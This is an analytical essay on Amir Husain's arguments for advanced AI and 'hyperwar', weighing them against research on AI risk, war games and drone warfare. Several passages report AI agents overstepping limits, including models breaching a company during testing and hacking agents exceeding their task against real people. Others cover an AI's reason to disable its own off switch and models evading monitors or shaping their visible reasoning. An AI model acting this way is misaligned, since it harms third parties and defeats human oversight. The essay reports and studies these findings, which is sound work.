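# Amir Husain on advanced AI, hyperwar and bans on autonomous weapons

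## Amir Husain and the argument of "The Sentient Machine"

Amir Husain is a technology entrepreneur and author in Austin, Texas. He founded SparkCognition, which sold artificial intelligence to industry and to the US military. He also wrote *The Sentient Machine* (2017), a book for general readers in which he urges people to develop AI as far as it will go. With John R. Allen, a retired four-star general of the US Marine Corps, he developed the idea of "hyperwar", conflict in which humans make almost none of the decisions in the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. He opposes bans on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He bases these views on his belief that AI will take over more and more decisions, no matter who tries to hold it back.

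### Husain, SparkCognition and John Allen

Husain grew up in Pakistan and became fascinated by computers at age four. When Eng (2019) profiled him in the magazine article *Amir Husain Is Building the Future of A.I*, he held 27 US patents and sat on IBM's board of advisers for Watson, the company's question-answering system.

Husain started SparkCognition in 2013. Most of its customers were industrial. *SparkCognition Unveils New Defense-Focused AI Company* (Glover, 2020) lists oil and gas, aviation and telecommunications. The company's software predicted equipment failures, analysed text and blocked cyberattacks. It raised $100 million from investors in 2019. It also formed SkyGrid, a joint venture with Boeing, to manage airspace for autonomous aircraft.

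According to Washington Technology's *AI firm forms new federal group* (2020), SparkCognition had sold AI to government customers since the year it was founded. In May 2020 it moved that work into a subsidiary, SparkCognition Government Systems, which offered the armed services software and complete systems. Husain said at the launch that the company had "invented AI-powered weapon systems", built prototypes of a few and patented many more. Boeing's venture arm had invested in the parent company, and Inside Defense reported that one of the venture arm's vice presidents became the subsidiary's general manager.

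Allen joined the subsidiary's board. He had commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan and served as deputy commander of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, chaired the company.

Husain therefore had a commercial interest in much of what he predicted. He argued that armies would need AI while he ran a company that sold it to them, and his co-author on hyperwar became a director of that company's defence arm. SparkCognition's own press published their collection *Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century*. Some of the endorsements for *The Sentient Machine* also come from this circle, as Simon & Schuster's page for the book carries praise from Allen and from Boeing's chief technology officer. This doesn't make Husain wrong, and he mentioned his company's military work openly in interviews,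 but it is a reason to look for support from people without a commercial interest.

Husain no longer runs SparkCognition. In January 2024, SparkCognition (2024) announced that Pervinder Johar would become chief executive on 26 February and that Husain would remain a director. Husain's own biography, at Milken Institute's *Amir Husain*, dates the end of his time in charge to the end of 2023 and gives the company's valuation under him as $1.4 billion. SparkCognition now trades as Avathon, and its defence subsidiary as Avathon Government. According to the same biography, Husain remains on the parent company's board and chairs several newer ventures, including a maker of humanoid robots for factories.

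### Four terms

Husain defined his terms in a January 2018 podcast interview, WhoWhatWhy's *Be Afraid or Be Involved*. Narrow AI performs well in one domain. His example was a chess program that beats grandmasters but cannot drive a car, recognise objects in a picture or hold a conversation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would learn and work across domains as broadly as a person can, so one program could take up sport, law and art and keep learning. He uses "superintelligence" for AGI that far surpasses the human mind.

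The American military strategist John Boyd developed the OODA loop, the cycle of "observe, orient, decide and act" that a fighter or commander repeats in combat. Whoever completes the cycle sooner changes the situation before the opponent has finished reacting, so the slower side keeps acting on outdated information. Husain concludes that a small force with a fast loop can beat a larger one, and he expects AI to shrink the loop "down to nothingness".

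A machine with a human in the loop cannot take a given action until a person approves it, and people remain slow. Husain regards this approval as a temporary stage in civilian life as well as in war. He suggested that once most cars drive themselves, the remaining human drivers may be the hazard. He also expected some governments to keep people in the loop merely to give them something to do.

### The case for building advanced AI

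The book places AI at the end of a long history of delegation. In the chapter excerpted by Simon & Schuster, Husain begins with stone tools, which only directed the force of human muscle. Domesticated animals and then the steam engine of 1698 supplied power that did not come from people, though people still decided when to use it. In 1801 the French weaver Joseph Marie Jacquard built a loom that followed patterns on punched cards. Husain traces computer programming back to the loom's separation of instructions from machinery.

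Husain expects decisions to pass to machines next, as networked sensors and devices spread in three waves. Devices in the first wave measure things such as a pulse or the pressure in a turbine, and people analyse the results. In the second, the devices build models and make predictions. A wearable, for example, recognises what its owner is eating and warns of an allergen. The third wave is a trillion fully autonomous devices, including fleets of drones that dust crops, deliver medicine, police cities or hunt and kill in swarms (groups of machines that coordinate with one another through software). At this point, he writes, "the human starts to leave the loop". The reason seems to be the number of devices, since nobody could approve the actions of a trillion machines one at a time.

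He thinks people should welcome this because they need the help. Library Journal's *The Sentient Machine*, a review from the time of publication, lists the looming problems he names as health care, energy, financial systems and security. For security, the most concrete example, Husain cites the security firm Kaspersky Lab, whose products were identifying about 323,000 new malware files a day, up from 70,000 in 2011. No team of human analysts can read files at that rate. "It is only AI that can protect us from AI," he writes, in a passage quoted in a review at Mal Warwick on Books.

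That is a good argument for narrow AI. Malware detection, diagnosis and the prediction of turbine failures are all single-domain jobs, and someone could accept all of them and still see no need for a machine with general intelligence, let alone a sentient one. Library Journal's reviewer also found Husain less specific and less persuasive on AGI. The malware example is awkward for another reason, which is that AI creates some of the need for AI. A *New Yorker* notice on the publisher's page points out that if Husain is right that only AI can deter the misuse of AI, then AI is already forcing people to build stronger AI.

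Husain next claims that nobody can stop the technology. In the 2018 interview he argued that someone else would have found relativity had Einstein never lived, and that Abdus Salam and Steven Weinberg reached the same theory while working independently in different countries. These cases show that discoveries don't depend on any single scientist, but they are much weaker evidence about whether societies can change when a technology arrives. Husain himself allowed that relativity without Einstein might have come "a decade or two" later, and people who worry about AI safety would welcome a delay of that length.

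He also appealed to competition between states, contrasting $150 billion of Chinese government spending on AI over five years with about $5 billion in the United States. The American figure is extrapolated from spending of $1.1 billion in 2015 and $1.2 billion in 2016. The Chinese figure is misleading and appears to be a misreading of China's 2017 national plan, which set one trillion yuan, roughly $150 billion, as a target for the output of the country's core AI industry in 2030, not as a government budget. China did intend to lead the field by 2030, as Husain said, but his thirtyfold gap in public spending is not good evidence that America was losing a race.

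The most radical part of the book is about machines with their own purposes. The blogger Quional, who largely agrees with Husain, summarises it in *Book Review* as a reply to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had warned that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence. Husain rejects bans, treaties and heavy regulation as ineffective. He proposes that people develop AI fully, let it evolve its own will and purpose, and recognise it as an extension of human evolution that might carry intelligence beyond Earth. Quional adds that fear of a hostile AI is speculation without empirical support, and that an autonomous intelligence would not necessarily want its makers dead.

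In Quional's summary, the sentient machine is humanity's "successor and collaborator". A collaborator works with people who are still around, whereas a successor may not need them. The evolutionary precedent is not reassuring, since Australopithecus, the toolmaker with which Husain opens his history, is extinct. Either outcome is acceptable to someone who cares above all that intelligence continues and spreads, but anyone who cares about what happens to human beings needs a further argument that the machines' purposes will leave room for them.

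### Jobs, and how far off AGI was

Husain was less optimistic about work than his reputation suggests. He told WhoWhatWhy that new jobs would probably not replace lost ones one for one, and he called the usual reassurances platitudes. He argued that people bring two things to work, muscle and mind. Engines took over most of the heavy muscle work, and people moved to work that needed thought. If machines take over that work too, people will have nothing else to contribute. The argument is fairly strong, though it leaves out work that customers value because a person does it, such as care or live performance.

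Husain wanted governments to start on a new social contract while AI was still mostly assisting people. Technology would meet everyone's material needs, "gainful employment" would take on another meaning, and people would be free to pursue knowledge. He compared this to *Star Trek*. He did not say who would own the machines or how their output would reach people without wages. The reviewer at Mal Warwick on Books calls the book's answer "cavalier", because many people have neither the wish nor the training to spend their lives pursuing knowledge. Husain conceded in the interview that, judging by their record, governments would probably not discuss the new contract in time.

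In the same interview, Husain said "we are not at the cusp" of AGI. This was a common view in the field. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes a survey in which leading AI scientists strongly expected machines to match typical humans in most professions within the century, but thought it very hard to say when.

The judgement was reasonable in 2018 but would be hard to defend in December 2026. The chess program in Husain's example could not hold a conversation or recognise a picture. A single leading model can now do both, write software, and work as an agent on long, many-step tasks with little supervision. The gap in breadth between narrow AI and Husain's AGI has therefore mostly closed. His definition also requires a program to keep learning as a person does, and whether today's systems meet that requirement depends largely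 on how strictly one reads it. Either way, most of the years he hoped policymakers would use to prepare have passed.

### Danger without malice

In 2014, Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, quotes this remark along with Musk's suggestion that AI might be humanity's biggest existential threat. Husain called the demon line unhelpful, though he said Musk probably held subtler views. His main response was to ask what Musk proposed to do, given that a ban would not work. Even if Musk has a point, Husain said, "then what?" That is a fair question about policy, but it doesn't show that the danger is smaller than Musk thought, because a risk can be real even if it is hard to prevent.

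Quional does address the danger, and argues in support of Husain that there is no inherent reason to expect an autonomous intelligence to want its creators dead. Hawking had already answered that argument. In a 2015 question-and-answer session, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill. The person has nothing against ants, but the dam serves a goal unrelated to them, and they cannot do anything about it.

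The same reasoning explains why an off switch may not be enough. Whatever its task, a system that plans well enough can foresee that being shut down would prevent it from finishing. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or resent people. Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?* sets out this argument and notes that researchers are working on ways around the problem.

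Husain's proposal makes the problem harder, because Hawking's worry applies to machines whose goals differ from ours, and Husain would let machines evolve a will and purpose of their own. He could answer that such purposes would grow out of human knowledge and so resemble human ones. That may be true, but Library Journal's reviewer says his chapters on AGI are vague because such an intelligence is likely to be incomprehensible to us. If so, nobody can promise that it will be friendly. Readers disagree about how much of this Husain concedes. One Goodreads reviewer takes him to accept that there is a real danger if people fail to program AI against harming humanity, which already grants much of Hawking's argument.

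In 2017 both sides were arguing about machines that did not exist. Some evidence has since emerged, and it favours Hawking. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing and without human direction. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in a test of hacking ability went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it.

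These agents were not superintelligent, and AISI had asked its own to hack. A defender of Husain could call the incidents engineering failures. AISI treated its own that way. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and then resumed most of the work. Still, we can explain what happened without supposing that the models bore anyone ill will, and Quional's reassurance depends on harm requiring something like ill will.

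The computer scientist Stuart Russell has rebutted the common reasons for dismissing superintelligence. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Physics Today's reviewer of his book complains that too many authors write about the danger of superintelligence and too few about present harms such as unjust algorithms. Husain is also open to the criticism that he neglects present harms, since Library Journal's reviewer says he dismisses privacy concerns as a rhetorical distraction from the good that AI will do.

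### Safe and explainable AI

As a remedy, Husain told WhoWhatWhy, researchers should invest much more in safe AI, meaning techniques that make smart machines less dangerous to deploy, and in explainable AI, meaning methods that let people see why a system reached its result. He said his own team was working on safe AI. He thought scientists could make real progress in both areas even if the wider public debate never took place.

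Eight years later the field exists and employs many people, but the problem has grown faster than the solutions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on AISI's tests of frontier models before release. They write that "alignment is not solved", so developers cannot guarantee that a system will behave as they intend, and oversight has to compensate. They examine monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and find that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

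Today's models often write out their reasoning as text before they act, and a monitor can read that text for signs of trouble. This written reasoning is the closest thing in wide use to the explanations Husain wanted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. No other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

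Husain predicted that in cybersecurity AI would protect us from AI, and this is now true of monitoring AI agents. People cannot read everything that agents do, so the usual monitor is itself an AI model. Husain also expected human approval to drop away as machines improved. Once it does, oversight will depend mostly on these monitors, and AISI has found that they are becoming less effective.

This suggests that Husain was right to ask for more spending on safety research in 2018, but it counts against his hope that researchers could manage without the politics. Axios reports that some testers get far less time with new models than before, while the cost of computing rises and American companies race to release. Husain's own reasoning would lead one to expect this. He holds that fear of the others keeps every competitor from slowing down, and a company in that position has the same motive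 to cut short a month of testing as to ignore a ban.

### "The Cybernetic Society"

Husain returned to these questions in *The Cybernetic Society*, which Basic Books published in August 2025. Its thesis is that humans and computers have already fused. Software gives people information, people decide and act on it, and their actions become training data for the software. Perseus Books' description of the book presents AI as an "equal partner" and no longer a tool. The book therefore keeps the earlier book's idea of machines with standing of their own, but presents them as partners now instead of successors in the distant future.

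Husain's tone has changed more than his thesis. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Cybernetic Society* calls the book cautiously optimistic and finds that it gives equal weight to pitfalls and benefits. Husain writes with enthusiasm about Neom, Saudi Arabia's planned desert city, which is under construction, and about the robots in Amazon's warehouses. The autonomous drones and ground vehicles in Ukraine and Gaza, however, are "bone-chilling". Privacy also gets a different reception, with the reviewer listing it among the serious unanswered questions about brain-computer interfaces such as those made by Neuralink, Musk's implant company.

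If people and machines merged, Hawking's objection would lose some of its force, because it depends on their having separate goals. But the merger would have to include everyone, and Publishers Weekly's other unanswered question is who will be able to afford the implants.

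## What Husain and Allen mean by hyperwar

Husain came to the subject of war from cybersecurity, where attacks already arrive faster than people can read them. In an August 2017 interview with him on C4ISRNET's website, Fifth Domain reported that he had worked for years on automated cyber attack and defence when he met Allen, who was thinking about autonomy as a strategist. Husain dates their joint work to 2015 in *Hyperwar Ascendant*, a later article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. They published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, in July 2017, and ranked the coming change in warfare with cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg.

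The idea spread quickly among defence officials, partly because Husain and Allen promoted it to them. Husain presented it at a military conference in San Diego in February 2018. AFCEA's *Hyperwar Is Coming Faster Than You Think* (2018) reports that he predicted decision-making would become "federated, inexpensive, universal". At about the same time, a report by the GLOBSEC NATO Adaptation Initiative warned that the next world war could be a hyperwar. The report was hardly independent support, because Allen led the committee behind it (MeriTalk, 2018).

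The essay collection *Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century* followed in November 2018. SparkCognition (2018) lists eight contributors, five of whom held positions at the company: Husain, Allen (a board member), the novelist August Cole, the computer scientist Bruce Porter and the former Pentagon official Wendy Anderson. The other three, Robert Work, Paul Scharre and Jim Townsend, were fellows of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its chief executive praised the book in the same announcement. The contributors came from a small circle, though Scharre is also one of the theory's better critics.

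### The definition

In the Second World War, "hyperwar" referred to a global war fought in many theatres at once. According to MeriTalk, people later applied the word to the mix of guided bombs, stealth aircraft and electronic weapons in the first Gulf War. Husain and Allen take "hyper" in its Greek sense of "over" or "above". They redefine hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that a cycle takes almost no time. People supply "broad, high-level inputs", and machines plan, act and adjust.

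The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* distinguishes a human in the loop from a human "on the loop", who only watches and can intervene. When humans are "out of the loop", the machine does everything without them. The Phalanx gun on warships can work with a human on the loop. It picks out targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires by itself. This gives a ship a very fast last line of defence, but people still decide where the ship sails and whom it fights. In a hyperwar, most of those decisions would be made as fast as the gun makes its own.

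Husain and Allen have not kept to this standard. In an August 2018 follow-up for the U.S. Naval Institute, they wrote that autonomous weapons alone do not define hyperwar, and that much of its speed comes from AI that analyses intelligence and advises commanders. By December 2021, Allen was defining hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advancing technology, according to a talk summary in *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021). Almost any modern war would meet that definition, which makes "hyperwar is coming" a nearly empty forecast. The 2017 definition is the one worth testing because it makes the forecast a bold one.

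### Four claimed advantages

Husain and Allen claim that the side that automates gains four advantages. One is what they call infinite, distributed command and control capacity. People need rest after making so many decisions, but software doesn't tire, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware as often as it likes. The supply of "tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making" therefore becomes practically unlimited.

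Husain and Allen argue that perfect coordination would let small armies beat large ones, because a force needs to be stronger only at the place and time of the fighting. Machines could bring many sensors and weapons together at one point, strike, and scatter before the enemy can reinforce. Husain and Allen add that repeated blows of this kind will often dislocate the enemy psychologically. That effect requires people on the other side, since a swarm of machines cannot be demoralized.

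They also expect simpler logistics. Robots need energy and ammunition but no food or medical rescue teams. Remote-controlled drones bring only part of the benefit, because the signal delay rules out fast air combat, the enemy can jam the link, and the distant pilots still suffer from stress. The logistics claim is the weakest of the four, because robots need spare parts, mechanics and transport, and an army that treats its drones as expendable needs factories to replace them. In 2018 Husain and Allen proposed robotic "dark factories" to meet this need, which would move some of the burden from the battlefield to the production line without removing it.

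Husain and Allen use "instant mission adaptation" to mean that machines revise the plan while they carry it out. If a swarm loses a drone, the others can take over its task. New software can also give an old aircraft a new role without years of engineering.

### A planner that compares forces cell by cell

Husain gave his clearest picture of a machine commander in an article for a US National Defense University journal, Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*. Planners already use "correlation of forces" calculators, which compare the strength of two sides to estimate who would win. Husain would divide the battlefield into a grid, limited in both space and time, and make a separate comparison in every cell. The AI would work roughly like this:

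1. It uses sensors to identify the weapons in each cell.
2. It works out how large an area each weapon can affect within a time limit. A hypersonic missile covers far more ground in a few minutes than a tank does.
3. It calculates a coefficient for each cell, which measures one side's local advantage over the other.
4. It searches for a plan that does the most damage with the smallest force and the fewest losses, and treats a high coefficient as a sign of a quick win.
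5. It plays this game against itself millions of times and learns better ways to calculate the coefficients.

An army that is outnumbered overall may still have a large advantage in the few cells where the next ten minutes of fighting will happen. Husain argues that no human commander could follow thousands of changing coefficients, let alone act on them in time.

Researchers are already building software that drafts plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes large language models as showing potential for producing military options quickly. Learning by self-play is harder to apply to war. It works in chess because the program has the exact rules and the position of every piece. Husain's planner would need an accurate simulation of how weapons perform and how enemy commanders behave, and it would have to estimate whatever the enemy had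 hidden. If the simulation is wrong, playing more games will make the planner better at winning in the simulation but not necessarily in a real war.

His best evidence about combat has the same difficulty. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest called AlphaDogfight, in which an AI beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. Husain gives the score as 5–1, but it was 5–0. The program received exact data on its opponent's position, which a real pilot would not have. Husain acknowledges the questions about fairness but says, based on his own company's work on automated piloting, that "AI eventually wins". He is probably right about piloting, but a dogfight is short and has an obvious goal, unlike most of what a commander decides.

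### Why coordination matters: an illustration

Husain claims that a small force of drones under AI control could "always outmaneuver and outmass" a much larger conventional force at critical points. The example below, which does not come from Husain or Allen, uses the square law of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who devised simple equations for combat at the time of the First World War.

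Suppose that every weapon can hit any enemy in the fight and that all weapons are equally good. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If A and B are the numbers left on each side,

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA.

Dividing one equation by the other gives A dA = B dB, which means that A² − B² stays constant during the battle. To find the winner's survivors, subtract the smaller starting number squared from the larger one squared and take the square root. Here is what happens when 180 drones fight 300, always to the finish:

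| How the 300 fight | Result |
|---|---|
| All together | The 300 win, with 240 left |
| In three groups of 100, met one at a time | The 180 win, with about 49 left |
| In three groups of 100, but the last two join up after the first is lost | The larger side wins, with about 133 left |
| In two groups of 150, met one at a time | The larger side wins, with about 112 left |

If the 180 drones fight the three groups one at a time, about 150 survive the first fight, 111 the second and 49 the third. To beat all 300 enemy drones at once, each of the 180 would have to be almost 2.8 times as effective as an enemy drone. Good timing can therefore be worth as much as a large improvement in hardware, so the core of Husain and Allen's claim is sound.

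This advantage is also easy to lose. The smaller force wins only if the enemy stays divided into small enough groups and cannot regroup in time. An enemy with an equally fast planner would close up or try to catch part of the 180 alone. So "always" is too strong, because speed helps only against a slower opponent. If both sides automate, neither gains an advantage, although both have given up human control.

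### Are people the weak link?

Husain and Allen use the example of tired judges to show how fragile human decisions are. They credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with showing that a lack of glucose could lead judges to decide appeals incorrectly. Kahneman made the finding famous, but it came from *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. The paper examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the judges took a break to eat.

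The researchers did not measure anyone's glucose, and they could not tell which rulings were wrong, only that the share of favourable ones changed. Even that change may have little to do with fatigue. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that year that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who win much less often, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to suggest another cause. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will end their sessions mostly with short cases that get unfavourable rulings.

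The result may partly reflect how cases were scheduled, so it is a poor guide to how large the machines' advantage would be. People do get tired, though, and an officer who has been awake for two days will make mistakes.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make a deeper objection in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that AI makes prediction easier, and by prediction they mean using the information you have to fill in what you don't, such as the identity of an object in a photograph. A decision also needs data to predict from and judgement about which outcomes are worth having. When one ingredient becomes easier to get, the things people use with it become more valuable, so good data and human judgement should matter more.

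Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work where the data are good and the goal is clear. War often lacks both, because enemies hide and deceive, and people on the same side disagree about what they want. An army that depends on AI also gives its opponent a reason to corrupt the army's data and confuse its aims. They therefore expect uncertainty and organisational friction where others predict fast robotic wars.

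Husain's planner is a good test of this argument because someone has to choose its goal. Husain chooses the most damage for the fewest losses. A commander might prefer to capture a bridge intact, or to spare a unit whose destruction would bring another power into the war, but the planner's coefficients represent neither aim. Husain could reply that commanders will state such aims in advance, since he told Fifth Domain that they could continue to "supply intent". That would be enough for shooting down a missile, but in a campaign people often discover what they want only as events unfold, and in a hyperwar those events may be over too quickly for that.

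### Escalation

Husain and Allen raised part of this problem themselves. In the 2018 follow-up they welcomed the prospect of keeping soldiers out of danger, but conceded that war may become more likely once the losses are machines and so more "thinkable". They also expected greater precision to reduce civilian deaths, but saw that this could also make it easier to win political support for wars. They asked whether such wars would stay contained and left the question open.

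Scharre worries about what happens after the fighting starts. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he compares military algorithms with share-trading algorithms. Automated trading worsened a 2010 "flash crash" that wiped out about $1 trillion, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Regulators now use circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Battlefields have no circuit breakers, so Scharre fears a "flash war". He raised the possibility again in a later interview with 80,000 Hours.

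The comparison is useful because it shows that every program can work as designed and the combination can still go badly wrong. But it understates the harm a war could do, since prices mostly recovered the same day and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike. People may also have more time to intervene in a war than the comparison suggests, because ships and aircraft take time to move, although cyberattacks leave much less time.

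For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the research organisation RAND ran a wargame in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines. RAND's researchers concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. One exploratory game can show that accidental escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

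Other research is more reassuring. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from early 2023 in which players were unsure how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they kept combining diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. A separate RAND report for the US Air Force found that individual technologies are rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, and that the greatest danger is several technologies together making older causes of failure worse. But people made the decisions in the CSIS games, so the results are weak evidence about a war in which machines make them.

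In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose move had changed.

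Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they made the other side give in. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw; at most, they reduced the violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Deadlines changed behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit. That should worry anyone planning for hyperwar, although the deadlines were part of the story and did not limit the models' computing time. No people played in the tournament, so it cannot show that human leaders would have done better. However, Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

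Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of how consistent such models are, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. By changing the country and the wording they produced 9,514 prompts, and they gave each one to every model five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of those GLM answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

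The same model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some of this variation may come from the test itself, since the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary. Still, a commander who supplies the intent and leaves the rest to a machine needs to know roughly what it will do.

Both experiments tested general-purpose language models on nuclear crises, a very different task from steering a swarm. Husain told Fifth Domain that starting a war is a decision for people, and that pulling the trigger might need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and in small conflicts. He warned that "too little human control, too soon" would put transparency and safety at risk, and that too much would leave an army vulnerable to a faster enemy. This is more cautious than the collection,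 in which he and Allen promise that machines will provide an unlimited supply of strategic decisions. He did not say how an army could tell, before a war, that it had handed over too much control.

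## How the hyperwar forecasts compare with recent wars

Several wars since 2018 have put parts of the theory to the test. Husain and Allen made most of their checkable forecasts in two places, Husain's 2017 interview on C4ISRNET's website and their 2018 follow-up for the U.S. Naval Institute. They expected that:

- small, rich countries would gain power, because money and technology would count for more than population;
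- insurgents would use cheap autonomous weapons against countries that could not counter them;
- regional powers with nuclear weapons would act more freely against rivals without setting off a nuclear war;
- armies would revive old aircraft by adding autonomy;
- well-trained forces would lose some of their advantage, because software doesn't need years of costly instruction;
- poorly defended warships would hardly be worth sending to sea, and even aircraft carriers might face serious challenges;
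- a person might still pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, at least in peacetime and small conflicts.

Most of these forecasts concern autonomy, not drones in general. A drone that someone steers by video link has a human in the loop for the whole flight, so the wide use of such drones in a war supports the forecasts less than it seems to.

### Husain's own scorecard

In 2021 Husain wrote that most of the scenarios in the *Hyperwar* collection had "already come to pass". He gave two examples, which would be weak support for "most" even if both were sound.

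The first case is the September 2019 attack on Abqaiq, a Saudi oil-processing plant. One of the book's vignettes had described autonomous drones striking oil installations. Saudi officials counted 18 drones and seven cruise missiles in the real attack, which also hit an oil field. Husain deserves credit for foreseeing the target and the type of weapon. But he offers no evidence that the drones used AI, and they did not need it, because an oil plant does not move and an attacker can load its coordinates before launch. A drone that then follows a preset route by satellite navigation is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen its target.

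The second example is China's conversion of two old fighters, the J-6 and J-7, into drones. This was not a prediction, because Husain and Allen reported in their 2018 article that China had been doing it "for years". Husain gives a better example in the same 2021 article, where he reports that Azerbaijan turned Soviet-era biplanes into drones in 2020 and used them to find and attack air defences.

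### AI pilots, from simulator to real jets

Husain also cited the AI's victory in the simulated AlphaDogfight contest. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) confirms the 5–0 score, though the agency's programme manager said the AI had won "in this limited environment".

One of the limits was the gun. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules from the point of view of the team that came second. Nobody had to fire. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a narrow cone ahead of its opponent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

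(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

so it rose from zero at the far end of the cone to one at the near end. The exact data that the software received covered its opponent's speed, attitude and remaining health as well as its position. Rules like these reward very steady aim, and the winning program had practised on billions of examples.

The Aviation Week report *DARPA* adds that the human pilot sat in a chair and felt none of the g-forces of a real dogfight, which should have helped him. He could also learn between fights, which the software could not do. But both aircraft routinely broke the 500-foot separation rule that pilots follow in training, and the pilot said the AI exploited habits the rule had given him. The AI might well keep that advantage in real combat, where the rule doesn't apply.

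The gap in information between the pilot and the AI may also have been smaller than it sounds. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) say they designed the pilot's headset display to match what the AI received, though he still had to read it while flying. The agent built by Pope and colleagues also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0, so the result was not unique to one program.

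In September 2023 an AI flew a real jet, the X-62A, in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. A safety pilot was aboard the X-62A, and the Air Force has not disclosed who won. The War Zone's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies* reports that the F-16 sent its own position to the X-62A over a data link, which an enemy would not do. The data contained some noise, unlike the data in the simulator.

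Researchers have since begun to remove that aid. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that AI agents flew 27 intercepts in eight flights using data from an infrared sensor. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. The pilot in the cockpit can take control with a switch. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI now routinely flies mock dogfights at close range, and the next step is combat beyond visual range, where DARPA's programme manager said "many hard questions remain".

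Husain's claim that "AI eventually wins" therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2021, at least for piloting. The F-16 kit is also the best evidence for his forecast about old aircraft, since the F-16's design dates from the 1970s. So far, though, these are only tests with a pilot aboard.

### What a cheap drone costs

Husain's argument about cost does not depend on AI. He put the price of an American attack helicopter at $100–125 million and that of the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone, at about $2 million. His source for the helicopter price is a news story about an export deal that included weapons, so he was comparing the price of a package with what appears to be the price of the drone alone.

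A package price for the drone gives a fairer comparison. In 2021 Poland agreed to pay about $270 million for 24 TB2s with ground stations, weapons and training, or roughly $11 million each. At that price, the helicopter costs about ten times as much as the drone, rather than at least 50 times as much.

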